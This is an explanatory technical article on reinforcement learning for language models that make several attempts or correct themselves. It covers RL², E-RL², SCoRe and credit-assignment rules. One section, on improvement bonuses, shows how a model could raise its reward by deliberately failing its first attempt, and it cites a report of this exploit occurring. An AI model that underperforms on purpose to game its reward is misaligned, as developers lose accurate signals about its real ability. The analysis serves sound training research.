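# Multi-attempt and self-correction reinforcement learning for language models as meta-reinforcement learning

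## Background: attempts, episodes and trials

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after the main training on text, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Usually the model gets one try at each problem and one score for it. Some newer schemes give the model several tries at the same problem and reward it for its performance across the series. The model might answer and then revise, fail and try again, or play the same game three times. Researchers often call these schemes *meta-reinforcement learning*, after earlier work that trained systems to learn new tasks from a few rounds of experience.

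The comparison depends on whether training credits early attempts for later success. A failed first attempt that reveals something useful is worth making only if it receives that credit. The number of later attempts whose rewards count toward an early one therefore limits what a model can learn to do with its early attempts.

### Training on graded answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the *policy*, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. Training begins with the model writing a full response to a problem. A *rollout* is everything the model generates in one training sample, together with any feedback it receives along the way.

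A checker then scores the rollout. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives unit tests for code, answer verifiers for mathematics and theorem provers as examples. The score is an *outcome reward*, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It does not show which steps of the reasoning were right or wrong.

The training algorithm has to turn that single number into changes to the model's weights, and most algorithms do so with a *policy gradient*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the general shape of the update:

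$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \Psi \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and π is the probability the model gives token *a* after the text *s*. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make this token more likely. The factor Ψ measures how well things went, so a positive Ψ makes the token more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

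Everything then depends on what goes into Ψ, a choice known as *credit assignment*. A common starting point is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow the action:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ ranges from 0, where only the immediate reward counts, to 1, where a reward counts in full however late it comes. The *horizon* is how far into the future rewards count towards the credit for an action. Training for language models normally sets γ to 1, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, because developers treat the whole response as the unit to improve. A token near the start therefore shares in the credit for a correct answer thousands of tokens later. But the horizon ends with the response, so under ordinary training on single answers, the result of a second attempt does not affect the credit for the first.

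Raw rewards of 0 and 1 make for noisy updates, so most algorithms subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the model does on average. The difference is the *advantage*. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces the noise. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to supply the baseline, often one about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and the group provides its own standard of comparison:

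$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the problem contributes no reward signal. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, scored by a learned reward model, and raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark. To keep training stable, the method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy.

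GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a correct step in a failed solution becomes less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes this uniform treatment, arguing that only a small fraction of positions carry useful signal. For schemes with several attempts, it matters more that the responses in a group are independent. Even if the model tries a problem 64 times, it generates each response without the other 63 in its context.

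### RL²: rewarding a whole series of episodes

In meta-reinforcement learning, later attempts can build on earlier ones. The language-model schemes most resemble the version set out in *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016). A recent survey, *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), treats *RL²* as the first landmark among learners that adapt through memory.

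During training, the software draws a task from a large collection, such as a maze with a random layout and a hidden target. The agent plays a fixed number of *episodes* in that maze, each running from a start state to an end. Between episodes the agent returns to a starting position, but the layout and target stay the same. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step it receives the new observation, its own last action, the reward for that action and a flag showing whether the episode has ended. The software keeps the internal state between episodes and resets it only when it draws a new maze. Duan and colleagues call the series of episodes in one maze a *trial*, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total discounted reward over the trial.

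Learning thus happens at two speeds. During training, the weights change slowly, over many mazes. Once training is finished, the weights stay fixed, and the agent keeps what it learns about the maze during a trial in its internal state. Memorizing one route is of little use because the next trial brings a different maze, so the agent benefits more from a good way of searching and remembering the result.

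A two-armed bandit, modeled on a slot machine with two levers, or arms, shows why such an agent explores early. Each pull of arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Arm B either always gives 1 or always gives nothing, and in a new bandit the two cases are equally likely. Long training can build these odds into the agent's weights, but the agent cannot know which kind of B it has until it pulls B.

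With a single pull, the agent should choose A, which is worth 0.6 on average against 0.5 for B. With ten pulls, choosing A every time yields 6 on average, while trying B first yields 7.7. Half the time, B gives a reward of 1 on every pull, so the agent stays with it and collects 10. The other half, B gives nothing, so the agent switches to A for the other nine pulls and collects 5.4 on average. Training on the total reward therefore favors trying B first without a separate exploration bonus, even though B has the lower expected reward on that pull. This works only if the agent remembers the result of the first pull.

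The length of the horizon also matters. With two pulls, trying B first is worth 1.3 and pulling A twice is worth 1.2. If training discounts the second pull's reward to less than half its value, pulling A twice is worth more, and the agent learns to stay with A.

Experiments with trained networks support this. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network in much the same way on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, with randomly drawn payout probabilities. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward on new bandits than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed strategies, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal rule in their comparison. The network's performance fell to chance when the experimenters removed the reward from its inputs.

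Their eleven-armed bandit tests exploration more directly. One arm gives a reward of 5, nine give 1, and the last gives between 0.1 and 1, an amount that identifies the arm with the reward of 5. On the first of five pulls, the expected reward is 0.55 from the informative arm and 1.4 from any other. The trained network pulled the informative arm first, then chose the arm with the reward of 5 on every remaining pull.

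The value of exploration depends on how long the series runs. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, a greedy strategy that always takes the arm with the best record so far earned 6.6 over ten pulls of a five-armed bandit, the same as the Gittins index. Over 500 pulls with 50 arms, the greedy strategy earned 402.8, the RL² agent 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The agent's shortfall came at least partly from the training algorithm, since the same network matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it. The discount of 0.99 per step may also have contributed, since it reduced a reward 100 pulls ahead to about 37% of its value and one 500 pulls ahead to less than 1%.

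In small mazes, the agent's successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had found. But training had covered only two episodes per maze, and when the researchers allowed five, the third to fifth took between 42 and 44 steps. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that, in theory, a fully trained RL² agent reproduces the Bayes-optimal policy, the best possible strategy given how likely each task is. These agents came close to that policy only on small problems.

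Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that a whole trial is equivalent to one episode of a larger problem in which part of the state, the task the agent has drawn, is hidden. In that description, RL² trains an ordinary policy with memory over a horizon that extends past the resets.

### E-RL²: ignoring the reward of early episodes

RL² counts the rewards from every episode in a trial, so it favors exploration only when the later gain exceeds the reward given up. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced E-RL², a variant that removes this requirement by marking some episodes of each trial as exploratory. The network still receives the rewards from those episodes and keeps them in memory, but the algorithm sets them to zero when it computes the update. An action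 in an exploratory episode therefore gets credit only for rewards in later episodes.

The two objectives lead to different behavior in the bandit if arm A now gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the agent has two pulls. Pulling A twice has an expected total reward of 1.6, and trying B first has 1.4, so an agent trained on the total doesn't try B. When only the second pull counts, the expected reward is 0.9 after trying B and 0.8 otherwise. The E-RL² agent therefore tries B, because a failure on the first pull doesn't reduce the reward it is trained on.

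Stadie and colleagues tested both methods on Krazy World, a grid game whose colors and rules change from task to task, so the agent must learn which squares give rewards and which kill it. The RL² agents tended to find one rewarding square and stop exploring. E-RL² started erratically but reached the best final score of the four methods compared. It also solved many of a separate set of mazes, which RL² solved only sporadically. The researchers called E-RL² a less principled extension, and their evidence that zeroing rewards might produce useful exploration comes only from these two environments.

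Beck and colleagues fit both RL² and E-RL² into one formula, in which K is the index of the first episode whose reward counts. RL² has K = 0. A larger K lets the agent explore in early episodes without losing any reward that counts, which encourages risk-taking. RL² can also lead to exploration. In the eleven-armed bandit every pull counted, and the network still gave up its first payout for information. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the contrast in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* when they describe E-RL² as exploration only and RL² as exploitation only.

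### Conflicting names, and a table of correspondences

Papers in this field use "episode" and "trial" in contradictory ways. For Duan and colleagues, a trial contains episodes, while DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) puts trials inside episodes and acknowledges the reversal in a footnote. Wang and colleagues call the whole series on one bandit an episode and a single pull a trial. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) repeats the bandit tests of RL² but describes an "episode of length N" where RL² has N episodes. Newer work on language models is also inconsistent. *MAGE* (2026) groups episodes into "meta-episodes", while *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "repeated trials" to mean the individual episodes.

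In what follows the words have fixed meanings, whatever the original papers call things:

- An *attempt* is one complete try at a problem, ending in an answer that a checker could grade.
- An *episode* is one run of a task from start to end in the sense of meta-reinforcement learning. An attempt, a block of reasoning or a full game can play this part.
- A *trial* is a series of episodes on the same task, during which the model keeps its memory of the earlier ones.

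For a language model, the memory is the context window, the text the model can read while it writes. The table matches the parts of RL² to four families of schemes. The first row follows SCoRe, the method of *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and gives the second prompt as reproduced in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026). The second row follows *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and the third follows Qu and colleagues. The fourth covers Lin and colleagues and *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025).

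| Family | Task | Episode | Reset | Memory | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction without feedback | One problem | One attempt | A prompt that there might be an error | The problem and the first attempt | Both attempts |
| Retries after feedback | One question | One attempt | A new prompt after a wrong answer | Earlier attempts and the feedback | All attempts, up to a correct answer or the limit |
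| Progress rewards | One problem | One block of reasoning | None; a word such as "Wait" opens a new block | The reasoning so far | The whole reasoning trace |
| Several full episodes | One game or environment | One full run | The environment returns to a start state | Earlier runs, in some schemes with written reflections | All runs in that environment |

The last row is the closest fit. In the first and third rows, the model gets no external feedback on its performance during the trial, whereas the RL² network received its reward at every step.

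## How the reward rule decides what an early attempt is for

RL² and E-RL² differ in which episodes' rewards count. Anyone who trains a language model over several attempts has to make the same choice. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_N$ be the outcome rewards of the N attempts in a trial. Most training objectives in this field are then versions of one weighted sum:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_N r_N\,\right]$$

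𝔼 is the average over problems and the model's random choices, and the developer picks the weights $w$. Ordinary single-answer training has only the first term. RL² gives every episode a weight of 1, apart from discounting, and E-RL² gives the exploratory episodes a weight of 0.

The first attempt affects this sum in two ways. It earns its own reward, and it stays in the context window, where it changes what the later attempts can do. The policy gradient of the sum takes account of both. For the tokens of attempt $i$, the factor that the previous section called Ψ becomes

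$$C_i = w_i r_i + w_{i+1} r_{i+1} + \dots + w_N r_N$$

This is the attempt's own weighted reward plus every later one. Earlier rewards drop out because nothing in attempt $i$ can change them.

A developer can also use a different $C_i$ from the one the objective implies. A common choice is to keep only $w_i r_i$. Training then rewards the tokens of the first attempt only for that attempt's correctness, even if the objective gives later attempts large weights.

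In MAML, an agent plays some episodes, updates its weights on them and plays again. Stadie and colleagues found that the usual gradient for MAML leaves out how the choice of early actions affects the update. They added a term that reinforces those actions according to the reward earned after the update. With this term, the agent learned faster in Krazy World, although plain MAML eventually reached a similar score. The researchers hoped that the term worked by encouraging exploration but left that question open.

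### A direct attempt and a probing attempt

Suppose a model has two attempts at a programming problem and sees the test results if the first one fails. Its first attempt can be direct or probing. A direct attempt is its best guess at a full solution and passes with probability 0.5. If it fails, the retry also passes with probability 0.5. A probing attempt might be a program written to show how the tests treat an ambiguous case. It passes with probability only 0.3, but if it fails, the retry passes with probability 0.9. These numbers are invented, and chosen so that the better first attempt depends on the reward rule.

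If only the first attempt counts, a direct attempt is better than a probe because it succeeds with probability 0.5 rather than 0.3. If the reward is for solving the problem in either of two attempts, starting with a probe is better. A model that starts with a direct attempt fails twice with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it succeeds 75% of the time. A model that starts with a probe fails twice with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so it succeeds 93% of the time. *Learning to Correct* (Ildiz, Gozeten et al., 2026) trains models on this any-success objective.

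A cross-attempt discount γ lies between these two rules. The trial stops at the first correct answer, and a success on the second attempt is worth γ instead of 1. The expected rewards are

$$\text{direct: } 0.5 + 0.25\gamma \qquad\qquad \text{probing: } 0.3 + 0.63\gamma$$

The direct attempt is better when γ is below 0.2/0.38, or about 0.53, and the probe is better above that. Jiang and colleagues use 0.6 by default, so a modest reduction could change which one a model learns to do first.

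Another rule adds the rewards of both attempts and treats a solved problem as staying solved, so a correct first answer counts twice and a correct retry once. The direct opening earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 and the probe earns 0.3 + 0.93 = 1.23, so the direct opening wins narrowly. This rule is equivalent to doubling all rewards and using a discount of 0.5, which is just below the switching point.

Adding a third attempt puts the probe ahead if the retry rates stay the same. The direct opening then earns 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.875 = 2.125, and the probe earns 0.3 + 0.93 + 0.993 = 2.223. The probe earns 0.2 less than the direct opening on the first attempt, but 0.18 more on the second and 0.118 more on the third.

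| Rule | Direct | Probing | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 0.5 | 0.3 | Direct |
| Any success in two attempts | 0.75 | 0.93 | Probing |
| Two attempts, discount 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.552 | Direct |
| Two attempts, discount 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.678 | Probing |
| Sum over two, solved stays solved | 1.25 | 1.23 | Direct |
| Sum over three, solved stays solved | 2.125 | 2.223 | Probing |

Whether extra attempts favor probing depends on the reward rule. When the trial ends at the first success and a later success is discounted, a third attempt helps the direct opening more, because that opening leaves more failures to repair. The third attempt adds 0.125γ² to the expected reward of the direct opening and only 0.063γ² to that of the probe, so the switching point rises from 0.53 to about 0.58.

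Maximizing the solved-stays-solved sum means minimizing the number of failures before the first success, which is the goal of *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026), a method for training on retries. With a limit of two attempts, the direct opening leads to 0.75 failures on average and the probe to 0.77. With no limit, the probe does better, averaging 0.78 failures compared with 1 for the direct opening.

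### A probe is worth little until the model can use it

Training may never produce a probing first attempt, even if the reward rule favors one. The retry rate of 0.9 depends on a skill the model may not have when training starts. If a retry after a failed probe passed only half the time, probing would lead to success in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% of trials, against 75% for the direct opening. The retry rate has to exceed about 0.64 before even the any-success rule favors probing. Below that rate, training makes probes rarer, so the model gets less practice at using what they reveal.

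Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, demonstrated this trap in small environments. One was a bandit whose first arm always gave more reward than the average arm but less than the best. An untrained agent that finds a better arm doesn't reliably return to it, so exploring lowers its total reward and training teaches it to stay with the first arm. An RL² agent earned a total reward of 56.1 on average, while Thompson sampling, which needs no training, earned 123.3. Longer training did not help. In two of their three environments, Norman and Clune also tested a version in which exploring did not reduce early reward, and the standard methods improved considerably.

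The remedy was to train two policies. One is trained to maximize reward in its current episode. The other explores and is rewarded when the first policy then does better than before, regardless of the reward in its own episode. After training, the method tests how many exploration episodes to run before switching to the first policy. This combination scored 127.7 on the bandit. Unlike E-RL², it uses a separate policy for the later episodes, trained only to maximize reward.

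Language models have an advantage over these agents because pretraining has already given them some ability to use error messages. That may make the trap easier to escape, but a model must still use what it learns from a probe well enough to recover the reward it gave up by probing.

### What an improvement bonus does to the first answer

Some schemes add an improvement bonus, a reward for doing better on the second attempt than on the first. With a bonus of size $a$, the total for two attempts is

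$$r_1 + r_2 + a(r_2 - r_1) = (1-a)\,r_1 + (1+a)\,r_2$$

The right-hand side is the weighted sum again, with $w_1 = 1-a$ and $w_2 = 1+a$. Suppose training credits this total to every token in the rollout. If $a < 1$, a correct first answer still adds to the total, though less than before. If $a = 1$, it adds nothing, and if $a > 1$, it reduces the total.

Take $a = 2$ and a model that always makes a second attempt, even after a correct first one. Two correct answers earn 2. A wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 3. Spoiling a correct answer earns −1, and two wrong answers earn 0. An honest model with a first-attempt accuracy of 0.5 and a final accuracy of 0.75 averages

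$$0.5 + 0.75 + 2(0.75 - 0.5) = 1.75$$

If the model instead gives a wrong first answer on purpose and still reaches 0.75 accuracy on the second attempt, its average reward is 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. That is half a point higher, although the model has solved no more problems. Failing the first attempt on purpose would raise the reward even if it lowered final accuracy, as long as that accuracy stayed above about 0.58.

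*Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns of this risk for a reward based only on the difference between two answers. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* reports that the exploit occurred in its own code.

A cross-attempt discount makes the bonus less dangerous. If the first attempt gets credit for its own reward plus γ times the second attempt's reward and bonus, its credit is

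$$(1-\gamma a)\,r_1 + \gamma(1+a)\,r_2$$

A correct first answer then costs the model reward only if $a$ exceeds 1/γ. At γ = 0.6 the limit is about 1.67.

SCoRe, the two-attempt method of *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, credits each attempt only with its own reward. It adds a bonus of $a(r_2 - r_1)$ to the second attempt's reward, with a recommended $a$ above 1. The tokens of the first attempt therefore get $r_1$, and those of the second get $(1+a)r_2 - a r_1$. The model can no longer change $r_1$ once it starts the second attempt, so the term $-a r_1$ is only a baseline, and on average the second attempt is trained on $(1+a)r_2$.

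Under this credit rule, the bonus gives the second attempt more weight. The rule does not penalize the first attempt for being correct or reward it for helping the second. The two attempts are not fully separate, because the same parameters produce both and an update aimed at one can change the other.

### Crediting the whole rollout or each attempt

When the first attempt in a trial fails and the retry succeeds, a single reward for the whole rollout makes the tokens of both attempts more likely. A separate reward for each attempt makes the retry more likely and the failed attempt less likely. Jiang and colleagues use discounted credit, which covers the range between these rules and is the same as per-attempt credit when the discount factor is 0.

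Dao and colleagues object to whole-rollout credit because it rewards the reasoning that produced a wrong answer. They list SCoRe among the methods that spread credit over the whole rollout, although SCoRe's appendix describes a discount of 0. Their objection is true of a single rollout but weaker over many. In the example, a correct direct attempt always earns a credit of 1 under the any-success rule. A failed one earns 1 if the retry succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 0.5. The model therefore still learns to prefer the correct answer, but the difference in credit is smaller.

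Ildiz and colleagues prove that whole-rollout credit gives the right gradient on average for the any-success objective. The cost is noise, because the credit for a failed attempt depends on how one particular retry turned out. Their less noisy alternative replaces that outcome with its probability:

$$C_i = r_i + (1 - r_i)\,V_i$$

Here $V_i$ is the chance that some later attempt succeeds, given everything the model has written so far. A correct attempt earns 1, a failed direct attempt earns 0.5, and a failed probe earns 0.9, so this rule rewards the probe for making later success more likely. The rule is hard to apply in practice because a developer would need to estimate $V_i$ for every failed attempt.

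CAL-GRPO gives each attempt its own reward and multiplies the resulting advantage by the chance that all later attempts would fail, which it estimates from the other rollouts in the group. It does this because a better first attempt helps only when the retry would have failed. If retries succeed 90% of the time, raising first-attempt accuracy by one percentage point raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds by only 0.1 points. Without this multiplier, per-attempt credit counts the full point and so puts too much weight on early attempts.

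This correction changes how strongly training pushes the first attempt, but not in which direction, because a failed probe still gets a reward of 0, like any other failure. The proof that CAL-GRPO has the right average gradient assumes that later attempts don't depend on the content of earlier ones, but a probe is meant to inform later attempts. In the example, CAL-GRPO would favor the direct opening, even though the probe scores higher on the intended objective (0.93 versus 0.75).

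Dao and colleagues make a similar assumption for a different objective. They show that per-attempt credit minimizes the expected number of failures if a failed attempt affects later ones only by having failed. They also treat the expected number of further attempts after a failure as constant. In the example, that number is 2 after a failed direct attempt and about 1.1 after a failed probe. With no limit on attempts, the probe leads to fewer failures, but per-attempt credit would still train the model away from it. They acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic and adopt it to simplify the derivation.

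The experiments support per-attempt credit more strongly than the example does. Ildiz and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark with two attempts per problem. CAL-GRPO solved the most problems within two attempts, followed by plain per-attempt credit and then whole-rollout credit. Plain per-attempt credit produced the best first attempts, and CAL-GRPO produced the best retries. Each MATH result comes from a single training run. On small mazes, where the researchers repeated the training five times, CAL-GRPO again learned fastest, though all three methods ended with near-perfect results.

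Dao and colleagues compared credit rules on grade-school mathematics with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, keeping the retries and changing only how credit was assigned. Whole-rollout credit gave lower accuracy than per-attempt credit. However, they scored only first answers, and a rule that also rewards successful retries gives the model less incentive to answer correctly the first time.

On a puzzle in which the model had to write the shortest valid path through a chain of states, plain per-attempt credit instead did worse than whole-rollout credit, though CAL-GRPO still did best. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that plain per-attempt credit penalized failed attempts that had helped the next one succeed.

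In a harder version, one of two states near the end was a trap, chosen at random for each trial. A model that guesses independently on each attempt has a 0.75 probability of avoiding the trap at least once in two attempts, and accuracy stalled at about that level before rising further. To do better, the model has to remember which state failed and choose the other. CAL-GRPO got past the plateau earliest. But an ordinary failure reveals the trap, so the model never has to accept a worse first attempt to get that information. The puzzle therefore tests whether a model learns from a failure, but not whether per-attempt credit would let it learn to risk a failure on purpose.

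## Correcting an answer without feedback

In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its answer without being told whether it was wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defined the term and found that the leading models of the time were poor at it. Each model solved a problem, reviewed its solution and answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over the two reviews. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

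The researchers attributed the failure to the models' inability to judge their own reasoning. GPT-3.5 kept its GSM8K answer about three quarters of the time, and when it made a change, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. Some earlier papers had reported large gains, but they used the true answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under this setup, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

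*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputed this result and argued that the ability appears with unbiased prompts and at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. But Huang and colleagues had already tested Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo at temperature zero, with a review prompt that allowed for the answer being right or wrong, and both models still lost accuracy. In *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), whose tests included the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, prompted second attempts raised some scores and lowered others.

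In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to train models to correct their answers without feedback. In their method, RISE, the model writes a series of attempts at each problem. Each attempt is paired with an improved answer, which is either written by a stronger model or chosen as the best of 16 samples from the model itself. The model then learns to imitate these improved answers, with more weight on those that earn a high reward. The weight depends only on the answer's own reward, so an early attempt gets no extra weight for helping a later one.

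With a stronger model as teacher, Llama-2-7B scored 37.3% on GSM8K with one answer and 55.0% with a majority vote over five successive answers, compared with 51.0% for a vote over five independent answers. Without a teacher, and after one round of training, Llama-3-8B did worse with successive answers (73.8%) than with independent ones (80.7%). The sample revision prompt in the paper also includes a statement that the previous answer is wrong, so the model doesn't have to detect the error itself, which is the hardest part of intrinsic self-correction.

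### Where supervised training fell short

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduced SCoRe, which trains a model to correct its answers without a teacher or a statement that the first answer was wrong. After the first attempt, the model receives a prompt saying that there might be an error and instructing it to correct any error. A checker scores both attempts during training, but the scores never appear in the model's input.

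The researchers first tested whether supervised training would be enough. They collected pairs of attempts at MATH problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash and trained the model on selected pairs. One method, STaR, kept only the pairs in which the second attempt fixed an error. Another, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with correct answers to the same problem. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were correct. The table compares the results with SCoRe's on 500 test problems. The last two columns show the share of all problems on which the second attempt fixed a wrong answer and the share on which it changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

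| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with correct pairs added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with correct pairs added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training with STaR only on successful corrections made the model turn even more correct answers into wrong ones than before. Adding pairs in which both answers were correct fixed this but left almost no net gain. After Pair-SFT, the model no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any correct ones wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this *behavior collapse*, in which the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then barely changes it.

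Pair-SFT also suffered from *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the mistakes the model makes later. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed its first answers, so its mistakes no longer resembled those in the training data.

Reinforcement learning deals with the shift, because every update uses fresh attempts from the current model. It does not by itself prevent collapse.

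### Why plain two-attempt training collapses

Kumar and colleagues next ran ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts. They trained only the second attempt, expecting it to improve more than the first. Instead, both attempts improved and the gap between them did not grow. The model also changed its answer less and less often.

They attribute this to the training problems, which allow two equally good strategies. If only the second answer counts, a model gets a reward of 1 whether it fixes a wrong first answer or answers correctly at once and repeats itself. If the first answer counts too, answering correctly at once and repeating the answer gets 2, while fixing a mistake gets only 1. Once a model has learned to answer its training problems directly, learning to correct mistakes as well would not increase its reward. On new problems, some of its first answers are wrong, and it repeats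 them instead of correcting them.

The base model's poor revisions also create a more immediate incentive to copy the first answer. Doing so every time would have raised its second-attempt accuracy from 41.4% to 52.6% without any new skill. Once a model mostly copies, it produces few successful corrections for the policy gradient to reinforce.

Kumar and colleagues compare the collapse to the *memorization problem* in meta-learning, which Yin, Tucker and colleagues described in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019). A meta-learner should use a few examples from a new task to work out what the task requires. But if one fixed model can solve all the training tasks without the examples, the meta-learner can ignore them, and it then does badly on new tasks that require them.

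In image classification, researchers avoid memorization by shuffling the labels between tasks. Cats might be class 1 in one task and class 3 in the next, so the model has to look at the examples to know which label to use. Yin and colleagues call such tasks mutually exclusive because no single model can solve them all at once. The SCoRe paper reverses the term, stating that memorization is likely when tasks are mutually exclusive, but the problem arises when they are not.

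In the RL² mazes, the agent had to use its memory because it could not know where the target was until it had explored. In a mathematics problem, the statement already determines the answer. The first attempt gives the model no outside information, so a single policy could in principle answer every training problem without looking back at its first attempt.

A second attempt can still help if checking a solution is easier than finding one, or if the model needs more computation than one answer allows. Qu, Zhang and colleagues give the second reason for RISE, and expect it to apply to reasoning problems but not to factual questions, where a model that lacks a fact cannot recover it by trying again.

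### Stage I: practice on the second answer

SCoRe trains in two stages, and the first is meant to make copying less attractive. The model earns a reward only for its second attempt and pays a penalty if its first attempt drifts from the base model's:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_2 - \beta_2 \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \right]$$

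Here $x$ is the problem, π_ref is the frozen base model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The weight β₂ was 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. A weaker penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applied to both attempts throughout training.

The strong penalty largely blocks the direct strategy. It keeps first answers about as good as the base model's, so the model can raise its reward mainly by revising better. Kumar and colleagues concede that this looks wasteful, since a better first attempt should lead to a better second one. The penalty is meant to start the next stage with a model that already improves its answers when it revises them.

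Stage I resembles E-RL² in that only the later reward counts, but it gives the first attempt no credit for the second attempt's success, and its penalty discourages any change to the first attempt.

### Stage II: both answers and a bonus

Stage II starts from the Stage I model, drops the strong penalty and rewards both attempts. The second attempt also earns a bonus of ten times the change in score from the first. In some experiments, the model also revised first attempts from the base model, because its own might have drifted by then.

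SCoRe credits each attempt only with its own reward, so this bonus is never applied to the tokens of the first answer and doesn't reward the model for failing first. After a wrong first answer, a correct second answer receives 11 and a wrong one 0. After a correct first answer, a correct second answer receives 1 and a wrong one −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus encourages keeping a correct answer as strongly as repairing a wrong one. Individual updates are less even because a repaired answer receives 11 and a preserved one only 1, which may affect what a model learns in a run of limited length.

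The horizon in SCoRe is therefore a single attempt, so its reward does not train the model to write a first answer that is easier to check or repair. The model can still learn to use what is already in memory well, as RL² agents do.

The researchers tried a longer horizon by adding a discount of 0.8 and a bonus of 1 to plain two-attempt training, and the model collapsed as before. This is weak evidence against longer horizons in general, because they left out Stage I and used a tenth of the usual bonus. Combining the usual bonus with that discount would have created a different problem, because a correct first answer would have lowered the first attempt's credit by 7.

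### What SCoRe achieved

The paper reports that SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 percentage points. Self-correction here means the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second, which was −11.2 points for the base model and +4.4 for SCoRe. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which this happened fell by 14.4 points, while the share on which the model corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2 points, or six problems out of 500. However, SCoRe gave fewer wrong answers on the first attempt, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with just under 10% for the base model.

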